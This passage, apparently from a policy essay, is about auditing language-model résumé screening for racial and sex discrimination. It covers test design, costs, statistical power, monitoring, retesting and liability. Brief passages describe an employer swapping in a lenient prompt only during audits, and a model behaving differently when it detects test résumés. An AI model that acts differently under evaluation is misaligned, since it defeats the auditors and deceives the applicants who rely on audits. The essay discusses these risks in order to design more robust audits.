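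This method can also cover written summaries, which New York's audit leaves out partly because prose has no selection rate. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) used 250 invented personas to generate résumés for a social work job. A second language model stood in for the person who reads the summaries and decides. The auditor can calculate a selection rate from the second model's decisions, though a recruiter might react differently to the same summaries.

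### What 24,000 model calls would buy

Suppose an employer wants to test its current prompt and a planned rewrite. The auditor prepares 500 résumés, many near the pass mark, and makes eight versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. The model rates each version, makes a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranks it against others in sets of four.

500 résumés × 8 name groups × 3 formats × 2 prompts = 24,000 calls

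There are enough ranking calls for each version to appear four times under each prompt, once in every position. The plan is fairly large for a single employer. Vohra and Ravikiran's main run used 5,994 requests per model, while Gao and colleagues needed 48,048 evaluations per model for one yes-or-no question.

Developers usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word. If a résumé takes 800 tokens and the job description and instructions take 700, the plan uses about 55 million input tokens. These would cost about $55 at an assumed $1 per million tokens and $550 at $10. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and output costs five times as much as input, the total rises to about $240 or $2,400. Rates differ widely between models, but in this range the calls would probably cost less than the staff time needed to prepare realistic résumés and analyze the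 results.

The yes-or-no decisions under one prompt give 1,000 matched pairs of Black and white names. The smallest gap that the auditor would detect four times out of five is roughly:

2.8 × √(share of pairs with different answers ÷ number of pairs)

In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, the smallest detectable gap with 1,000 pairs is 2.8 × √(0.058 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.1 percentage points. The racial gap they found was about the same size, so the plan would have had a good chance of detecting it but could easily have missed a gap half as large. Comparing only Black women with white women leaves 500 pairs, which raises the smallest detectable gap to 3.0 points.

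An audit that compares three groups with white candidates, and women with men, in each format and under each prompt makes 24 comparisons. About one would look significant by chance, and correcting for this further raises the smallest gap the audit can detect. The auditor should publish this minimum gap for each comparison.

The plan would miss bias that comes from anything other than names. In Tan and colleagues' experiment with résumés without names, languages and hobbies were enough to produce gaps between groups. The prompt told models to use the full range of scores, which could have exaggerated the gaps, so the researchers later repeated the test on four smaller models. The average disparity was 0.067 with that instruction, 0.064 without it, and 0.061 when the prompt asked for identical scores for identical candidates.

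The plan also wouldn't detect employer A's internship rule, which applies the same way whatever name is on the résumé. It leaves out the recruiter who sees the model's answer and any barrier that stops a disabled applicant from completing the application. If the model detects that the résumés are a test, the results may not reflect its ordinary behavior.

### Monitoring real decisions job by job

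Employer A's rule shows up only in the results for real applicants. The auditor should calculate those results separately for each position, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend, and using the employer's actual cut-off, as Gerchick and colleagues propose. For a language model, the employer also has to log the prompt and model version behind each decision, and it needs applicants to state their race and sex.

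Software for continuous monitoring is available. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an Amazon tool that recalculates bias measures for each scheduled period and sends an alert when the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. The paper also proposes a different monitor that adds up small excesses over several periods.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each month, about half of them pass, and the women's pass rate is always four points lower. The margin of error for one month is about 4.4 points, so no single month looks unusual. A cumulative monitor that tolerates a gap of two points would calculate:

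new total = old total + this month's gap − 2 (or zero, if the result is negative)

The total grows by two points a month. If the alarm is set at ten, it goes off in the fifth month.

Few employers receive that many applications for one job. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and even 30 people give a very rough estimate. An alarm can also go off just because the mix of applicants changed.

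Language models make it easier to look for the cause of a gap. The employer can rerun the logged applications with the names swapped, and then again with one criterion, such as an internship requirement, deleted from the prompt. If swapping the names shrinks the gap, the names are affecting the model's output. If deleting the internship requirement shrinks it, the employer has to ask whether the job needs an internship. If neither change shrinks the gap, the cause probably lies elsewhere in the résumés or in who applied.

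### Testing again after a change

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that audit evidence expires whenever the developer changes the model, so an organization can't certify its system once and has to audit it continuously. It recommends four routines:

- use a fixed model version where the developer offers one, and record which model answered each request;
- audit again after a notice that the model will be withdrawn, a redirect to another model, or a change in the fingerprint (a code that identifies the system behind an answer);
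- test the decision itself as well as any amount attached to it, because bias can move from one to the other;
- document the prompt, its version and the rules for interpreting the output, so that a change in the test doesn't look like a change in the model.

Roy and colleagues would also reassess a system after changes to its answer format, its screening rules or who may override them.

A full test after every edit is unrealistic if recruiters rewrite their prompts every day. An employer could instead keep a few hundred past applications and run them through the model before and after each edit. If the edit changes two outcomes out of 400, a brief look at those two may be enough, but 60 changed outcomes would call for the full test. The employer would first have to run the old prompt twice to see how many outcomes change without an edit. This shortcut could easily miss an edit that harms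 a small group, such as Native American applicants if they make up only 12 of the 400.

Research on reducing the work of retesting is at an early stage. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) starts with a varied sample of cases and then concentrates its queries where they reveal most about the gap between groups, so an audit needs significantly fewer of them. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) derives mathematically which updates leave a gap between groups unchanged, but it focuses on traditional predictive models and leaves language models for future work.

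The design also depends on the employer knowing that something has changed. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a chatbot may have no control over the model version and no record of it. If every substantial edit to the prompt requires a test, some employers will keep a bad prompt to avoid testing a new one.

### Do the criteria predict good work?

None of these tests shows whether the model picks people who would do the job well. The traditional method is to compare applicants' scores with their later performance, but an employer sees the performance only of people it hired. To learn about the others, it could interview a random sample of applicants the model rejected, without showing interviewers the model's scores. Suppose the model rejects 800 applicants, the employer interviews 40 of them, and the interviewers would hire eight. That suggests the model rejected about 160 suitable people,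 although the true number could plausibly be from 80 to 280.

Expert judgment is quicker but less reliable. Roy and colleagues made résumés stronger or weaker and asked 15 specialists to compare them. On average, the specialists agreed with the intended order 81% of the time, so a model that disagrees with one expert may not be wrong.

If the criteria do predict performance but still exclude one group more than another, the employer could look for a less discriminatory alternative, a procedure that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap. Critics object that such a search could go on forever, since the next version might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, provide a rule for when to stop. A company retrains its model repeatedly with random variations, discards versions that don't meet its business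 needs, and keeps the one with the smallest gap. It may stop when:

value of reducing the gap by one point × expected further reduction (in points) ≤ cost of training one more model

If a company values a one-point reduction in the gap at $2,000 and another model costs $100, it can stop once the expected reduction from the next model is 0.05 points or less. The company doesn't know the expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. The company could show this limit to a court. In tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than ten were enough.

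An employer could search among prompts in the same way, without training a model. This might work because, as *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found, prompts with similar overall accuracy can give different answers to individual questions. But those questions were not about hiring, and *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) notes that the costs and benefits of such searches in real employment still need study. The guarantee from Hays and colleagues also assumes that each version comes independently from the same random procedure, which is not the case when a recruiter rewrites a prompt after seeing the last result.

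Trying many prompts also makes it easy to mistake luck for improvement. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true gap of five points, and the employer tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. On average, the smallest measured gap would be less than one point. The employer therefore has to test its chosen prompt again on new applications.

In a federal lawsuit, the applicant has to prove that a better alternative exists. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, point out that applicants rarely have the computing power or data to train a rival model, and that developers often protect theirs as trade secrets. Their method trains as few as seven small models and extrapolates from them to estimate how far a large model could reduce its gap without becoming less accurate. They have tested it only on synthetic data. If the applicant's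 expert can edit the employer's prompt, the expert can look for a better alternative without training any models.

### Access to prompts, logs and a secret test set

A company that knows when an audit will take place can prepare for it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how an online platform could switch to a more lenient model during an audit and switch back afterwards. An employer could do the same by adding one line to its prompt. The paper proposes that auditors bring their own data with known correct answers. In hiring, the data could be résumés with clear differences in qualifications. A model that passed everyone during the audit would then have equal pass rates across groups, but the auditor could see that it had passed clearly weaker candidates.

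The auditor can also rerun a random sample of past requests from the logs. If the new answers differ from the logged ones by more than the model's normal variation, the employer is probably not showing the auditor the setup it uses.

Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws give auditors a connection that lets them run any test they like without seeing the model's weights. For a prompted model, the prompt and the logs are probably more useful to an auditor than the weights. The main difficulties are legal and administrative, because logs contain applicants' personal details and prompts may be confidential.

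A regulator could also keep its own set of test applications. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) says such a set must be large and resemble the people the system serves, or the audit may overestimate or underestimate the gap between groups. For example, résumés for office jobs would reveal little about how an employer screens nurses. The paper proposes that several auditors share the work by exchanging summary statistics. This helps if they all test the same configuration, but combining results from different employers' prompts would bring back the problem with pooled ratios.

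The regulator would have to keep its set of test applications secret and replace it regularly. It could submit them through the employer's ordinary form, which would test the whole process, including the recruiter. Submitting them this way would also deceive the employer and take up recruiters' time, so the regulator should do it sparingly.

Full access to every employer is unnecessary. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell audits, propose that regulators fully examine a small percentage of audited systems and run them alongside the developers and auditors. That would give the other employers a reason to report honestly. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider giving independent researchers a right of access, as the EU does for very large online platforms. They worry that vendors will otherwise share less, partly because of what their own study found.

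### Which tests should developers run?

A developer can test a model once for thousands of customers. *BiasLab*, a study by academic researchers, shows what such a test might look like. It gave ten models statements about six workplace topics in 12 languages, along with a mirrored version of each statement. Repeating each version 30 times produced 43,200 responses. The results make it easy to compare models but don't show which applicants a model would reject.

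*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that developers' responsibilities are more indirect than direct, because the effect of a bias depends on how someone uses the model. It recommends that developers report structured information about how a model's behavior varies with group attributes, so that others know where to look for bias. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) supports this view with experiments in which bias was closely tied to particular domains, such as financial decisions. It concludes that the developer may be a less effective target for liability than the company that adapts the model, unless the developer can obtain data on how that company uses it.

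A reasonable split of the auditing work would have developers publish general tests for each version and keep the old version available long enough for customers to compare it with the new one. Vendors would test their products with a range of typical criteria. Employers would test their own prompts and monitor their results.

Each company might rely too much on the others' testing. An employer might present a developer's good result as proof that its own screening is fair, even though the employer's prompt has changed the outcome. To prevent that, the law could make the employer responsible for testing the final configuration, even if other companies have already run their own tests.

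### Cost, false reassurance and teaching to the test

Small employers may not be able to afford all these tests. The correspondence test suits them best, because it works even for an employer with 60 applicants a year. They usually lack expertise, but a vendor could build the 24,000-call plan into its product, and a city could publish a similar tool for employers that prompt a chatbot directly. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say that automation has let them offer compliance at a fraction of the cost of a manual audit, though they are describing their own product. Monitoring by race and sex makes much less sense for a small employer, and a law could reasonably require it only above a certain number of applicants.

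Better tests could also lead more people to trust the software more than they should. Gerchick and colleagues recall that when Local Law 144 took effect, a news report said companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". A certificate based on 24,000 calls might convince even more people of that. Auditors should state which configuration they tested, when they tested it, and the smallest gap they could have found. Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to be able to reach an overall conclusion under clear guidelines, which would help applicants who can't interpret a table. But a plain "pass" would still be misleading if the configuration may change a week later.

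Employers will also adapt to whatever test the law requires. That is welcome if they remove a real bias, but it is a problem if their prompts work well only on the test résumés or if developers train models on a public test set. Auditors can reduce this risk by changing the names on real logged applications, which gives them new material for each audit.

### Would liability or disclosure do more?

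Some people would rely less on audits and more on lawsuits. Burrows, the former EEOC chair, argues that disparate-impact law is one of the few legal incentives to make sure automated hiring systems work as advertised. She gives the example of a settlement the agency won in 2021 for women a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done similar work successfully. A yearly table of ratios wouldn't have required the company to show that the test related to the job.

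Liability also adapts to the technology, because an employer that fears a lawsuit has reason to test the prompt it actually uses and to check for bias by religion as well as by race. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a way for courts to divide blame between the vendor and the employer, by tracing a risk to the vendor's design choices and weighing how carefully the employer checked the tool.

But lawsuits depend on someone noticing the harm and being able to prove it. If a model lowers one group's pass rate by two percentage points across 100,000 applications from that group, about 2,000 people lose a chance at a job, and none of them can tell. Anyone who does sue has to prove their case with fewer resources and less information than the company, as Cen and colleagues describe.

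Requiring employers to publish the criteria in their prompts would cost less than either. A disability group could then object to "a stable work history" before anyone had collected statistics. Some applicants would tailor their résumés to the published criteria, but they already do that with job advertisements. Publishing the criteria wouldn't show how the model applies them, and a prompt that looks neutral can still produce a large gap between groups.

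Audits seem better than liability at finding problems that no applicant can see, but less effective at making employers fix them. Both depend on records of prompts, model versions, applications and outcomes. A legislature willing to adopt only one measure should probably require employers to keep those records and open them to auditors and courts.
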